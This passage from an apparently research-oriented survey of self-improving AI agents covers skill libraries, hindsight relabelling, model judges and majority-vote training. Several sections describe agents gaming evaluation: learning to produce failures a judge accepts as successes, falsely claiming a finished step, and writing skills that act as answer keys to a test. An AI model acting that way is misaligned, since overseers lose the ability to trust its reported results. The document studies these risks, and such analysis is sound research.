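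*EvoSkill* (2026) admits skills more strictly. Its agent studies questions it got wrong, with the right answers available, and writes skills to prevent similar mistakes. One skill makes the agent check that it has not copied a number from the neighbouring cell of a financial table. The system then keeps the versions that do best on a separate set of questions. According to Li, this avoids the redundant and conflicting skills that build up under greedy acceptance, where the system keeps every apparent improvement. Li reports gains of 7.3 points on OfficeQA and 12.1 on SealQA, two question-answering tests, and credits them to the selection rule. Without a score for greedy acceptance on the same tests, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from selection rather than from the skills themselves.

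EvoSkill relies on known answers for both diagnosis and selection. An agent that invents its own tasks usually doesn't have them. It can still run its programs, as SkillWeaver does, but checking that a program runs is a weaker test than checking that its answer is right.

### Three ways to inflate a library

A skill library can grow while adding little or nothing to what the agent can do. The new skills may not work, they may duplicate existing ones, or they may work but the agent never uses them again. These problems need different remedies. Running a skill can show that it doesn't work, but a duplicate passes the same test as the original, and a skill that nobody will need may pass too.

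A judge that reads a skill without running it may miss even the first problem. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a large library generated from sources such as code repositories and journal articles. GPT-5.2 rated the quality of each generated skill from 1 to 5, and so many scored 4 that the differences between subject areas had no clear meaning. Excluding skills that scored below 3 removed only about 3% of them. Even if nearly all the skills were good, a judge that gives most of them the same score is little help in finding the bad ones.

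Model grades are sometimes more informative than this. *SkillNet* (2026) reports that a model's grades closely matched those of human annotators on five qualities, including completeness and safety. The model is therefore a cheap substitute for the annotators, but neither set of grades measures whether an agent does better with the skill.

Duplicate skills can crowd out others that the agent needs. Voyager retrieves five skills for each new task, so five versions of the same wood-cutting program would leave no room for anything else. Even without exact duplicates, a larger library makes the right skill harder to pick out. Li reports an experiment in which an agent chose the correct skill about 96% to 98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills, but 78% from 128 and 64% from 256. Organising the skills into groups reduced this drop in accuracy.

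Studies of reuse suggest that agents often ignore stored skills or gain little from them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested human-written skills under increasingly realistic conditions. Pass rates fell when agents had to decide which skills to load, and fell again when irrelevant skills were mixed in with the useful ones. One model, Kimi, loaded skills in 86% of cases without being told to, but this did not improve its results.

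SkillFlow-Bench, which Li describes, tested how agents reuse skills from libraries they built themselves. Each agent began with an empty library for each family of related tasks and added or revised skills as it worked. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.65% to 71.08%, and GPT 5.3 Codex lost 6.02 points. Kimi K2.5 used skills in 66.87% of cases but gained only 0.60 points, so frequent use of a library is weak evidence that it helps. Stronger systems tended to keep a few skills and revise them, while weaker ones accumulated many files of little value.

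A skill can also be hard to reuse because the agent wrote it for a single task. In SkillsBench, self-written skills helped most clearly on a task to stop a web page from jumping about as it loaded. The skill named the exact parts of that page to fix and listed every element the test would check. It was in effect an answer key and would be of little use on another page.

Poor labelling is another obstacle to reusing skills. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, examined 138,133 public skill files and found that 52.3% gave no guidance on when to use the skill. In a simple search test, the right skill ranked first 88.5% of the time if its description met the standard and 82.6% if it did not. The gap is modest, and people wrote many of these files, but an agent that labels its own skills can make the same mistakes. SkillWeaver's agent had a function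 for finding recipes by cuisine but failed to use it when asked to save a hamburger recipe.

### Pruning and retesting

An agent can also review its stored skills, because admission tests make mistakes and needs change. Retesting could remove many invalid skills. Suppose a second judge with the same error rates examines the library of 285 valid and 140 invalid skills. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it keeps about 271 valid skills and 28 invalid ones, and the invalid share falls from 33% to 9%. If it makes exactly the same errors, it approves all 425 again. A retest in a different situation, such as a new Minecraft world with an empty inventory, is therefore more useful than another look at the original evidence.

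Li's survey gives two measurements of what happens without such maintenance. AutoRefine, which regularly merges similar skills and deletes weak ones, passed 35.6% of travel-planning tasks. Without merging and deletion, it passed 31.1%, its library grew 4.5-fold, and its utilisation rate fell from 0.71 to 0.08. SkillOps, which also repairs and retires skills, succeeded on 79.5% of household tasks in a text-based simulation, but only 71.9% without this maintenance. Both comparisons removed several kinds of maintenance at once, so the figures can't show how much of the harm came from faulty skills and how much from clutter.

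Some systems treat a change to the library as provisional. PSN, another system in Li's survey, reverses a change if the success rate on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. With three pass-or-fail tasks, a single new failure is enough. This quickly protects against edits that break other skills, but three tasks cannot cover everything that depends on the edited skill. SkillGen compares results with and without a new skill, counting the failures it fixes and the new ones it causes. It can therefore reject a skill that works well on its own task but causes failures on others.

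Deletion can remove useful skills. A skill for a rare emergency may go unused for months, so a rule that deletes rarely used skills would remove it. A skill may also fail during reuse because the agent used it incorrectly. Zheng and colleagues describe a recipe search that returned nothing because the agent had typed "chocolate chip, -nuts" into a function that needed ordinary words. If the system attributed the failure to the function, it might rewrite or delete a skill that worked.

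## LMA3: naming the goal after the attempt

When Voyager fails at a task, it stores no program from the attempt, even if it did something useful along the way. The agent LMA3 looks for other goals that its own attempts happened to achieve and learns from those. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*. LMA3 is autotelic, meaning that it also generates its own goals.

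Relabelling means choosing a goal to fit a finished attempt. The technique comes from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which illustrates it with someone learning to shoot a hockey puck into a net. If the puck misses to the right, ordinary trial-and-error training gives no reward and the player learns little. Relabelling treats the shot as if the net had been where the puck went, so the player learns how to hit that spot.

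LMA3's goals are sentences rather than coordinates, so a language model has to describe what each attempt achieved, and the description can be wrong.

### How LMA3 learns

LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text simulation of a kitchen with seven ingredients, four tools and seven pieces of furniture. Each episode lasts 25 steps. At each step the agent picks one of the 30 to 50 available commands, such as opening the fridge or slicing an apple. Every episode starts with the kitchen in the same state, and the same actions always have the same results. The simulation supplies no goals or score.

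ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) fills three roles, each with its own prompt. The goal generator proposes tasks, the relabeller names goals that the agent achieved in a finished attempt, and the reward function judges success. The solver is much simpler. It stores a list of actions for each goal description, and the agent replays that list when it pursues the goal.

In the first episode the memory is empty, so the agent acts at random. The relabeller then reads the record of the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. The reward function checks each goal against the same record, because the relabeller may have listed some that the agent didn't achieve. For a goal reached at step *t*, the system keeps the actions from the start up to step *t* and attaches a reward to the last one. This makes the attempt a positive training example for a goal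 that the agent may never have pursued. If the memory already holds a sequence for that goal, the agent keeps only the shorter sequence.

For the next 4,000 episodes, the agent draws its goals at random from those that the relabeller found and the reward function validated. The goal generator then takes over. It reads the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has reached, and combines two to four of them into a larger goal. For example, it proposed serving a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair, with frying, roasting and placing the food as subgoals.

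The agent replays the stored sequences for the subgoals one after another. One time in five, it cuts the last sequence short at a random point. It uses any remaining steps for random actions, favouring those it has rarely tried, which gives the relabeller new results to describe. The reward function then judges whether the agent achieved the main goal, the subgoals and the new relabels.

Colas and colleagues state that the agent practises only validated goals in the first phase, but they do not mention validation when describing the memory. The agent may therefore also store relabels that the reward function rejected.

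### One attempt, step by step

Suppose the goal generator proposes making a fried, sliced potato, and the agent takes these six actions:

1. Open the cutlery drawer
2. Take the knife
3. Take the yellow potato
4. Slice the yellow potato
5. Cook the yellow potato in the oven
6. Open the fridge

The agent takes its first four actions from a frying sequence in its memory. It stops following the sequence before it reaches the stove and acts at random. It uses the oven, which roasts the potato instead of frying it.

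| Goal | Source | Verdict | What happened | New entry in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a fried, sliced potato | Goal generator | No | Not achieved | None |
| Slice a yellow potato | Subgoal | Yes, step 4 | Achieved at step 4 | None, already stored |
| Fry the yellow potato | Subgoal | No | Not achieved | None |
| Roast a sliced potato | Relabeller | Yes, step 5 | Achieved at step 5 | Actions 1 to 5 |
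| Look inside the fridge | Relabeller | Yes, step 6 | Achieved at step 6 | Actions 1 to 6 |
| Find a knife and cut a potato with it | Relabeller | Yes, step 3 | Achieved at step 4 | Actions 1 to 3 |

The agent failed at the proposed goal but still learned how to roast a sliced potato. It also achieved the goal in the last verdict, but one step later than recorded. The stored sequence therefore ends with the agent holding a knife and a whole potato, and it will fail whenever the agent replays it.

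The rule of keeping the shorter sequence makes this mistake hard to undo. The rule works well for the fridge, because a later attempt that opens the fridge directly will replace the six actions with one. But if a later attempt cuts a potato correctly in four actions, the agent will keep the faulty three-action sequence. The goal generator may also use the faulty entry as a subgoal, much as a Voyager program can call an invalid skill. The reward function may reject the result, but the algorithm has no step that deletes the entry. A false rejection does less damage, because the agent can roast another potato in the same kitchen and be judged again.

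The relabeller's prompt contains similar mistakes in the sample answers that ChatGPT was supposed to imitate. One answer gives step 84 for finding a knife and cutting a potato, but the player slices the potato at step 85. Another puts cooking an onion before cutting a bell pepper, but the player cut the pepper first.

### How often the verdicts were right

Colas and colleagues compared the reward function's outputs with human labels for 100 attempts, of which 56 were successes and 44 were failures. The function accepted 91% of the successes and 9% of the failures. That is about 51 successes and 4 failures, so about 7% of the accepted attempts were false completions. With only 44 failures, the true share of failures it accepts could plausibly be between about 4% and 21%.

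The test does not show how many false relabels get past both the relabeller and the reward function. Both use the same model, so the reward function may repeat the relabeller's mistakes instead of catching them, a risk that also arises when retesting a skill library.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) measured how much a second check helps when a language model relabels failed attempts at web tasks. Three human raters judged samples of the accepted relabels. They found 5.9% invalid with a single judge, 4.4% when the same model relabelled and checked, and 2.9% when a different model checked. This order would be expected if a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, but the samples were small, with about ten invalid relabels out of 169 for the single judge and four out of 137 for two different models.

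Colas and colleagues also used programs to test LMA3 on 69 goals they had written themselves, such as slicing a red apple or opening the dishwasher. The agents learned to reach many of these goals during training. Afterwards, a program searched each agent's memory for action sequences that achieved any of the 69, whatever description the agent stored them under.

| Version | Share of the 69 goals achieved after the search |
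|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 98% |
| Without human tips | 99% |
| Without human tips or goal generator | 98% |
| Without human tips or step-by-step reasoning | 96% |
| Agent trained directly on the 69 goals | 100% |

The search raised the scores because the relabeller had sometimes overlooked one of the 69 goals and described something else. The 98% therefore measures what the agents did rather than how accurately the language model labelled it. The goal generator made no difference to this score, so relabelling, practice and random exploration were enough for these mostly simple goals. The hardest goal was to make and eat the dish in the kitchen's cookbook, and only two of the five full LMA3 runs did so.

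### Nine thousand goals

LMA3 found about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes. Many of them describe similar behaviour, since "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two. Colas and colleagues therefore also grouped goals by their first word and measured diversity in two ways. If *p* is the share of goals that begin with a given word, then:

*D*⁰ = the number of different first words

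*D*¹ = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

*D*¹ gives less weight to rare words. If 97 of 100 goals begin with "cook" and the other three begin with "open", "hide" and "eat", *D*⁰ is 4 but *D*¹ is only about 1.2. Both measures still count synonyms such as "grab" and "pick" as different first words.

The human tips were eleven sample goals in the relabeller's prompt, such as "use the oven for the second time", which replaced simpler ones such as "roast a white onion". They had a large and lasting effect on diversity. Diversity fell sharply without step-by-step reasoning. The goal generator added only a little diversity, and nearly all its goals were some form of recipe. Much of the variety therefore came from how the relabeller described attempts, which people had influenced by choosing the examples.

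### What a success rate means when the goal comes last

A relabeller that can describe any outcome can find a success in almost every attempt, so a high success rate is not evidence that the agent can reach a goal set beforehand. In the same way, a hockey player who moves the net after every shot never misses, however poor their aim.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a method that builds a store of advice from an agent's past attempts. Half of those attempts had passed, and relabelling raised the passing share to about 66%. Adding each failure a second time, as a success at a different task, would be enough to cause this rise, since 50 passes and 50 failures would become 100 passes and 50 failures.

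A fairer test is to name the goal first and ask the agent to reach it again. Colas and colleagues did this with samples of 200 goals, some discovered by the agent itself and some only by other agents. But the language model's reward function judged the results, so it could repeat the mistakes that had put false goals in the memory. The test is also easy for an agent's own goals, because in CookingWorld replaying the stored actions always works if the label is true.

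A high success rate is therefore impressive only if the goals are new or useful. To measure novelty, Colas and colleagues counted the goals that only one agent had found and compared each one's meaning with that of the nearest other goal. Full LMA3 did best on both measures, though an unusual description can refer to ordinary behaviour. The 69 goals are a better test of usefulness, because people chose them without looking at what the agents had done, and programs checked the results.

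### Learning from true labels

The hockey player still learns something from each shot. If a certain swing sends the puck two metres to the right, it does so whatever the player was aiming at, and knowing this will help when the net really is there. Relabelling can therefore be a sound way to learn, even though it is a poor way to measure success.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, worked out when this defence holds for the original technique. They proved that relabelling introduces no bias if the same action in the same situation always has the same result and the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. The guarantee no longer holds when results depend on chance. In a building with 100 rooms, for example, a button might send the agent to a random room and lock it in. The button reaches any particular room only 1% of the time, but relabelling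 always changes the goal to the room where the agent ended up, so every press looks like a success. Blier and Ollivier proved that training then overestimates the button's value, and in their experiment the agent learned to press it every time. LMA3 uses a different learning method, but it avoids this problem because nothing in its kitchen happens by chance.

Relabelling also saves data. Ding gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers well but fails its task because it picks one just above the price limit. A small model trained only on successful attempts completed 17.8% of 200 new web tasks, and adding relabelled failures raised this to 26.5%. Accurate labels accounted for much of the gain. When Ding removed the filter for doubtful relabels, 15% of the relabels were invalid and the success rate was 22.3%. Goals assigned at random gave 20.4%, still better than successes alone,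 so part of the benefit probably came from something else.

Starting from the attempt also avoids impossible tasks such as Voyager's copper swords. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had a language model explore websites first and write an instruction for each attempt afterwards, and it calls such instructions "feasible by definition". This is true only if the instruction matches what happened, so the same model checks each one. Training a small model on a larger model's attempts and instructions raised the small model's score on WebArena's automatically scored tasks from 1% to 16.3%. When the small model trained on its own attempts and instructions, it reached only 5%.

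Imperfect labels can help. In *CAST* (2025), only about 60% of the relabels for a robot's movements were accurate, but training on them along with other generated labels improved its navigation. Many of the wrong labels were probably partly right. One described the robot as following a path towards a building when it had left the path but was heading for the building.

Some relabels are guaranteed to be correct. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) trained a model to write programs that solve coloured-grid puzzles. A program that outputs the wrong grids still correctly solves a different puzzle, one that has those grids as its solution. Running the program produces this new puzzle, so no language model has to judge whether the program solves it.

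Even so, true labels were not always useful. A program that turns every grid blue, for example, is a perfect answer to some puzzle but probably teaches the model little. The model solved 29.3% of the training puzzles before this extra training and 34.7% after training on correct solutions alone. Relabelling a random selection of attempts gave only 32.4%, while relabelling a mixture of the most and least successful attempts gave the best result, 36.5%.

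Later methods therefore choose goals more carefully. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a task that a robot cannot yet do and relabels the robot's failures, so that what the robot learns from them carries over to the original task. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* describes an agent that practises goals it is making progress on. A language model writes each goal as a program that computes the reward, so the model doesn't have to judge every attempt.

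## SIMA 2 and PAE: training on tasks and scores from a second model

Voyager saves programs and LMA3 saves lists of actions, but the language models they use stay the same. SIMA 2, which plays video games, and PAE, which uses websites, train the solver, the model that attempts the tasks. In both systems, one model proposes tasks, the solver attempts them, and a third model scores the attempts. The solver then trains on the scored attempts.

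Training on the judge's verdicts makes false completions harder to undo. An engineer can find an invalid skill in a library and delete it, but training spreads the effect of a wrong verdict across the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The effect may then show up in tasks quite unlike the one the judge got wrong.

### SIMA 2 practises an unfamiliar game

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays 3D games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The solver is a small version of Google's Gemini model that learned mainly from recordings of people playing. The team then let it practise alone in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not trained on.

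During practice, a separate Gemini model proposes tasks that the agent can probably carry out from its current situation, such as gathering berries. Another Gemini model receives the instruction and a video of the attempt, and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.

The judge's rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. Because one score covers both, a higher score can mean that the agent completes more tasks or takes fewer unnecessary actions.

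The scores also influence which tasks come next. The agent had trouble at first with ASKA's crafting menu, so the task proposer concentrated on crafting until the agent had learned it. If the judge had wrongly scored the early attempts as successes, the proposer would have been less likely to keep setting crafting tasks, just as Voyager moves on from any task on its completed list.

### Which SIMA 2 results had an independent check

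To measure learning separately from the choice of tasks, the team had the agent practise a fixed set of tasks written by people. It succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them at first and on all of them after several rounds of training. Its average score rose above that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more.

The judge used in training produced all these scores, including the human ones. Unlike the human players, the agent had also practised these tasks under this rubric. The comparison therefore shows that the agent learned to score higher than people on this rubric, but not necessarily that it plays better.

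The team also tested whether the agent's learning carried over to new places. They used Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, which generates realistic scenes that respond to the player's controls. The agent practised tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team then tested it on tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and the trained agent beat the original on most of the nature tasks. The agent can't have memorised the natural scenes, but the training judge scored this test too, so any habits that misled the judge during training could also have raised the test scores.

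The best evidence comes from ASKA's technology tree, the order in which a player must collect materials and build things. Following people's instructions, an agent that had practised on the task proposer's tasks got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game's rules determine whether a shelter is built, so this result doesn't depend on the judge. But people chose the steps, so the run tested how well the agent followed instructions rather than how well it planned.

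The SIMA 2 team could have checked more of its results independently. It already had programs that detect success in ASKA from on-screen text, and it used them to compare SIMA 2 with an earlier agent, but it does not report their results for the agent that trained itself. For several other games, it had five people rate each video.

Without such a check, a rising score shows only that training made the agent do more of what the judge rewards. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge accepts those 20 and 8 of the 80 failures, giving a measured success rate of 28%. After training, the judge accepts 64 attempts. If it still accepts every success and one failure in ten, the agent now succeeds 60 times. But the agent may instead have learned to produce failures that the judge mistakes for successes. It could still succeed only 20 times, with the judge accepting 44 of the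 80 failures.

The score is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, people need to check the judge's verdicts on the trained agent's attempts, because attempts from before training may not include the new kinds of failure.

### PAE practises on websites

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar arrangement to train web agents. Its solver is LLaVa-1.6, an open-weight model that can read images. At each step, the solver receives a screenshot with a number on each button and link, writes out its reasoning, and chooses an action such as clicking or typing. It has up to ten steps per task. LLaVa almost never succeeded at first, so Zhou and colleagues trained it on attempts by a stronger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, before it began practising on its own.

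The task proposer, usually Claude 3 Sonnet as well, writes tens of thousands of tasks before practice begins. It often has little more to work from than a website's name, so some tasks are impossible. One was to find cinema showtimes on OpenStreetMap, which doesn't list them. The proposer must also choose tasks that can be judged from the last three screenshots and the agent's answer. Voyager similarly limited its tasks to those that the critic could check from the player's status.

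The judge receives the task, the agent's final answer and those three screenshots, and returns a verdict of success or failure. Its prompt includes a warning that the agent may well have made up its answer, and an instruction to reject claims that the screenshots don't support. The solver then learns to imitate every thought and action in the accepted attempts. Rejected attempts have no effect on training.

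Zhou and colleagues also tried two other kinds of judge. One assessed each step separately, but it too often counted unfinished tasks as complete, and training on its verdicts left the agent worse than before. The other wrote a program to check each task, but the programs often included made-up requirements, such as reaching a web address that did not exist. This made most tasks impossible to pass, which limited training.

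Zhou and colleagues tested the solver on 208 human-written tasks that it had not practised. The tasks were set on copies of a map site, a forum and a shop, and programs checked the results. The 7-billion-parameter solver succeeded on 18.0% of them before practice. The table shows its results after practice, by the model that proposed and judged the practice tasks.

| Task proposer and judge | That model's own success rate on the test | Solver's success rate after practice |
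|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2VL-72B | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 7.5% | 23.1% |

Even Qwen2VL-7B, which was much worse than the solver at using websites, could propose tasks and judge attempts well enough to improve the solver. The solver therefore can't have gained simply by copying a better agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to judging a task being easier than doing it. For example, it is easier to check whether a product is in a shopping basket than to find the product and put it there. But they also list the unreliability of open-weight models as judges among their limitations.

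The checking programs made mistakes too. On the original forum and shop tasks, about half of the solver's apparent successes were false, because it had guessed "no" or "N/A" on impossible tasks where that was the expected answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote easier tasks for those two sites.

On a second set of tasks, drawn from 13 live websites, practice raised the success rate of a larger, 34-billion-parameter solver from 22.2% to 33.0%. Claude 3 Sonnet was the judge in both training and this test, but here people also checked its verdicts on 200 attempts by each agent they compared. They disagreed with 8.6% of the verdicts, but the overall success rates they found differed from Claude's by only 1.7 points on average. Their check makes the gain much more credible than it would be if it rested on the training judge's scores alone.

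In one PAE experiment, the solver acted without first writing out its reasoning. It still improved on the practice tasks, as scored by the model judge, but it did much worse than the full version on the tasks that people had written and programs checked. Both the tasks and the judge differed between the two tests, so it is unclear which explains the different results.

### Fixed judges and judges that change

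PAE's task proposer and judge stay the same throughout training. Zhou and colleagues give only the asymmetry described above as a reason for relying on them, and they do not test a judge that trains alongside the solver. A fixed judge applies the same standard in every round, so scores can be compared across rounds.

Training the judge on its own verdicts could gradually change what it counts as success. If it accepted an attempt in which the agent put an item in the basket but never paid, training on that verdict would make it more likely to accept similar attempts, while the agent learned to produce more of them. The judge would then accept more attempts even though the agent completed no more tasks. Something similar can happen when a model trains on the majority vote of its own answers, because the training also changes the vote.

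A fixed judge avoids this drift but keeps making the same errors, which the solver may learn to exploit over many rounds of training. Engineers can update the judge without causing drift if they use new human labels instead of its own verdicts.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had a coding agent rewrite the prompts of a judge for web tasks and compared each version's verdicts with human labels. If a change made the judge accept more failures, the system automatically reversed it. The coding agent started from prompts that a human expert had refined over three weeks, and it further improved the judge's agreement with people.

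### How accurate model judges are

The most useful measure of a judge that selects training data is its precision, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded. Its recall, the share of successful attempts that it accepts, determines how much good data the system throws away.

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 attempts at web tasks and compared the labels with the verdicts of 12 model judges. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The judge from NNetNav, the method that writes instructions for finished attempts, had a precision of 52.5%.

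Some judges missed details of the task. In one case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge described it as purchased. Other judges accepted an agent's false statement that it had finished a step.

The benchmarks' own checking programs had higher precision (83.8%) but a recall of only 55.9%. One program expected the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

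Newer judges can do much better. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, which writes its criteria before it sees the attempt. When a model wrote the criteria and scored the attempt in one step, it tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done, much as LMA3 deliberately fits a goal to a finished attempt. The verifier then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion from the whole attempt, whereas PAE's judge receives only the last three.

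Rosset and colleagues compared it with two older judges on two sets of attempts that people had labelled. The agent succeeded in roughly 57% of attempts in set A and 17% in set B. The precision figures below are estimates derived from the published error rates.

| Judge | Failures accepted, set A | Precision, set A | Failures accepted, set B | Precision, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 45% | about 70% | 60% | about 22% |
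| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22% | about 80% | 40% | about 30% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1% | about 99% | 8% | about 63% |

Even the Universal Verifier's precision drops sharply on set B, mainly because the agent failed far more often there. The verifier also rejected about 31% of the real successes in each set.

A stronger model helps, but it can also make a judge too strict. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge cut the share of failures it accepted in set A from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successes it rejected from 24% to 44%.

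Some judges of desktop tasks have done better still. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports 99.0% precision for a judge that selects training data from attempts in 16 applications. Human annotators, who did not know the judge's scores, rated 475 of 480 accepted attempts as full successes and the other five as partial successes.

Screenshots still limit what any judge can find out. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), most of a judge's disagreements with people arose because another window covered the evidence or the right result was no longer visible. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that a model judge gave the wrong verdict in 10.2% of audited cases. Using a simulated phone that records every change, they also found that agents made unexpected changes in 4.7% to 14.5% of attempts, depending on the model. Some of these changes never appear on the screen.

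Using a program as the judge doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a system that generates computer tasks and programs to judge whether attempts at them succeed. Expert reviewers agreed with the programs on 82.5% of 160 attempts.

Human labels are not perfect either. Using their own guidelines, Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that the experts in AgentRewardBench had labelled successful, and considered 8 of them failures. A judge's measured precision therefore depends partly on how strict the human labellers are.

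### What precision means for training

If a judge's precision is 70%, 30% of the attempts the solver learns to imitate are failures. Training can still help, because successes make up a much larger share of the accepted attempts than of all the solver's attempts. But it also teaches the solver to repeat the failures the judge accepts.

Suppose 20 of a solver's 100 attempts succeed, 10 fail convincingly and 70 fail obviously. The judge accepts 18 of the successes, 8 of the convincing failures and none of the obvious ones, so its precision is 18 out of 26, or 69%. If the solver learns to reproduce the mix of accepted attempts exactly, its next 100 attempts will contain about 69 successes and 31 convincing failures.

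The judge will then accept about 87 of the 100. Real success has risen from 20% to 69%, so the training has worked, but the measured rate has risen from 26% to 87%. Convincing failures have tripled, and another round would remove few of them because the judge accepts them almost as readily as it accepts successes. This example simplifies real training, where a failed attempt may still teach useful steps, such as how to find the right cereal.

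A judge's accuracy over all attempts can overstate its precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded. In the PAE check, people disagreed with 8.6% of the judge's verdicts. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were about equally common, as the similar overall success rates suggest, the judge wrongly accepted about 4% of all attempts. It accepted only 22% of the smaller PAE solver's attempts on the live websites, so nearly a fifth of those accepted would be failures.

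Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on training directly in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They trained the same phone agent four times, changing only the source of its reward, and measured its success with a rule-based checker. The table gives the highest success rate each version reached.

| Source of reward | Precision | Recall | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
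| Rule-based checker | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% |

The rule-based checker gave the best result, but it also scored the final test. Some of its lead may therefore come from the agent learning to satisfy that checker, a problem that also affects SIMA 2's scores.

Precision alone doesn't explain the order of the other three. GPT-5.2 was more precise than GPT-5-mini but produced a slightly worse agent, perhaps because it rejected about a quarter of the real successes. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate overall, but GPT-5.2 was more precise, and the agent trained with it did better at its peak. By the end of training, however, the two agents did equally well on the full set of tasks. The experiment only weakly supports the idea that false completions do more harm than false rejections.

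Engineers can make judging stricter by combining several judges and requiring more of them to approve. When Wang, Gu and colleagues accepted an attempt if at least three of six judging methods approved it, precision was 90.0% and recall 93.3%. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. That loss may be acceptable if the system can easily generate more attempts. But if the judges mostly reject successes of one kind, such as those that leave little trace on the screen, the solver will get little practice at them however many attempts it makes.

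## Models that write their own problems and grade by majority vote

A training system can also grade a language model's answers by majority vote. The model answers the same problem several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct, even if it gets less than half the votes. The method suits problems with a short final answer, such as a number, because a program can count which answers match. It doesn't need a second model or a person who knows the solution, so a model can train on problems it has written itself.

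Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on mathematics in *R-Zero*. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) did the same with arithmetic and algebra in *Self-Questioning Language Models*. They also tried programming problems, where the task proposer writes tests for the solver's code, so no vote is needed.

### One round of training

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model, a task proposer and a solver. In each round, the proposer trains first while the solver stays fixed. The proposer is prompted to write a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on how many of the answers agree.

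The trained proposer then writes 8,000 problems, and the solver again answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a problem only if between three and seven answers match the most common one. This filter is meant to remove problems that are too easy, too hard or badly worded. The solver then trains on the remaining problems, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other answer.

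R-Zero's proposer also writes an answer to each problem, but R-Zero does not use it as the label. Both roles start from the same model, so, as Chen and colleagues explain about their own system, there is no reason to trust the proposer's answer more than the solver's. In their system the two roles even share parameters, and the only human input is a prompt that names the topic.

If *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, R-Zero's reward for the proposer is:

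*r* = max(0, 1 − 2|*p* − ½| − *c*)

Here *c* is the share of the batch made up of similarly worded problems. This penalty discourages the proposer from repeating itself. Apart from the penalty, the reward is highest when half the answers match. Huang and colleagues base this on research suggesting that a solver learns most from problems at the limit of its ability. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, every answer earns the same reward, so training can't favor some answers over others.

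Chen and colleagues use a simpler rule. If *k* of the solver's *N* answers match the most common one, the proposer's reward is:

*r* = 1 if 1 < *k* < *N*, and 0 otherwise

Their published formula has 0 instead of the 1, but they explain that a problem earns nothing if all the answers differ. The table compares the two rewards for a solver that answers eight times. It leaves out R-Zero's penalty for repetition.

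| Answers that match the most common one | R-Zero | Self-Questioning Language Models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 of 8 (all different) | 0.25 | 0 |

### A wrong answer that wins the vote

Suppose the proposer asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by both. That range has 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, and six multiples of both. Those six appear in both counts, so the solver has to subtract them twice, which gives 33 + 20 − 12 = 41. A solver can easily subtract them only once and get 47.

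The solver's eight answers are 47, 41, 47, 53, 41, 47, 41 and 47. Four of them are 47, so 47 becomes the label. Since *p* is exactly ½, the proposer earns the full reward of 1 under both rules, and the problem passes R-Zero's filter.

The solver then answers the problem again during training, and each answer of 47 scores 1 while each 41 scores 0. Because the label is wrong, the 47s are false completions and the 41s are false rejections. R-Zero's training method makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for the same problem, so this problem makes the solver more likely to subtract only once.

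### Harder problems, less reliable labels

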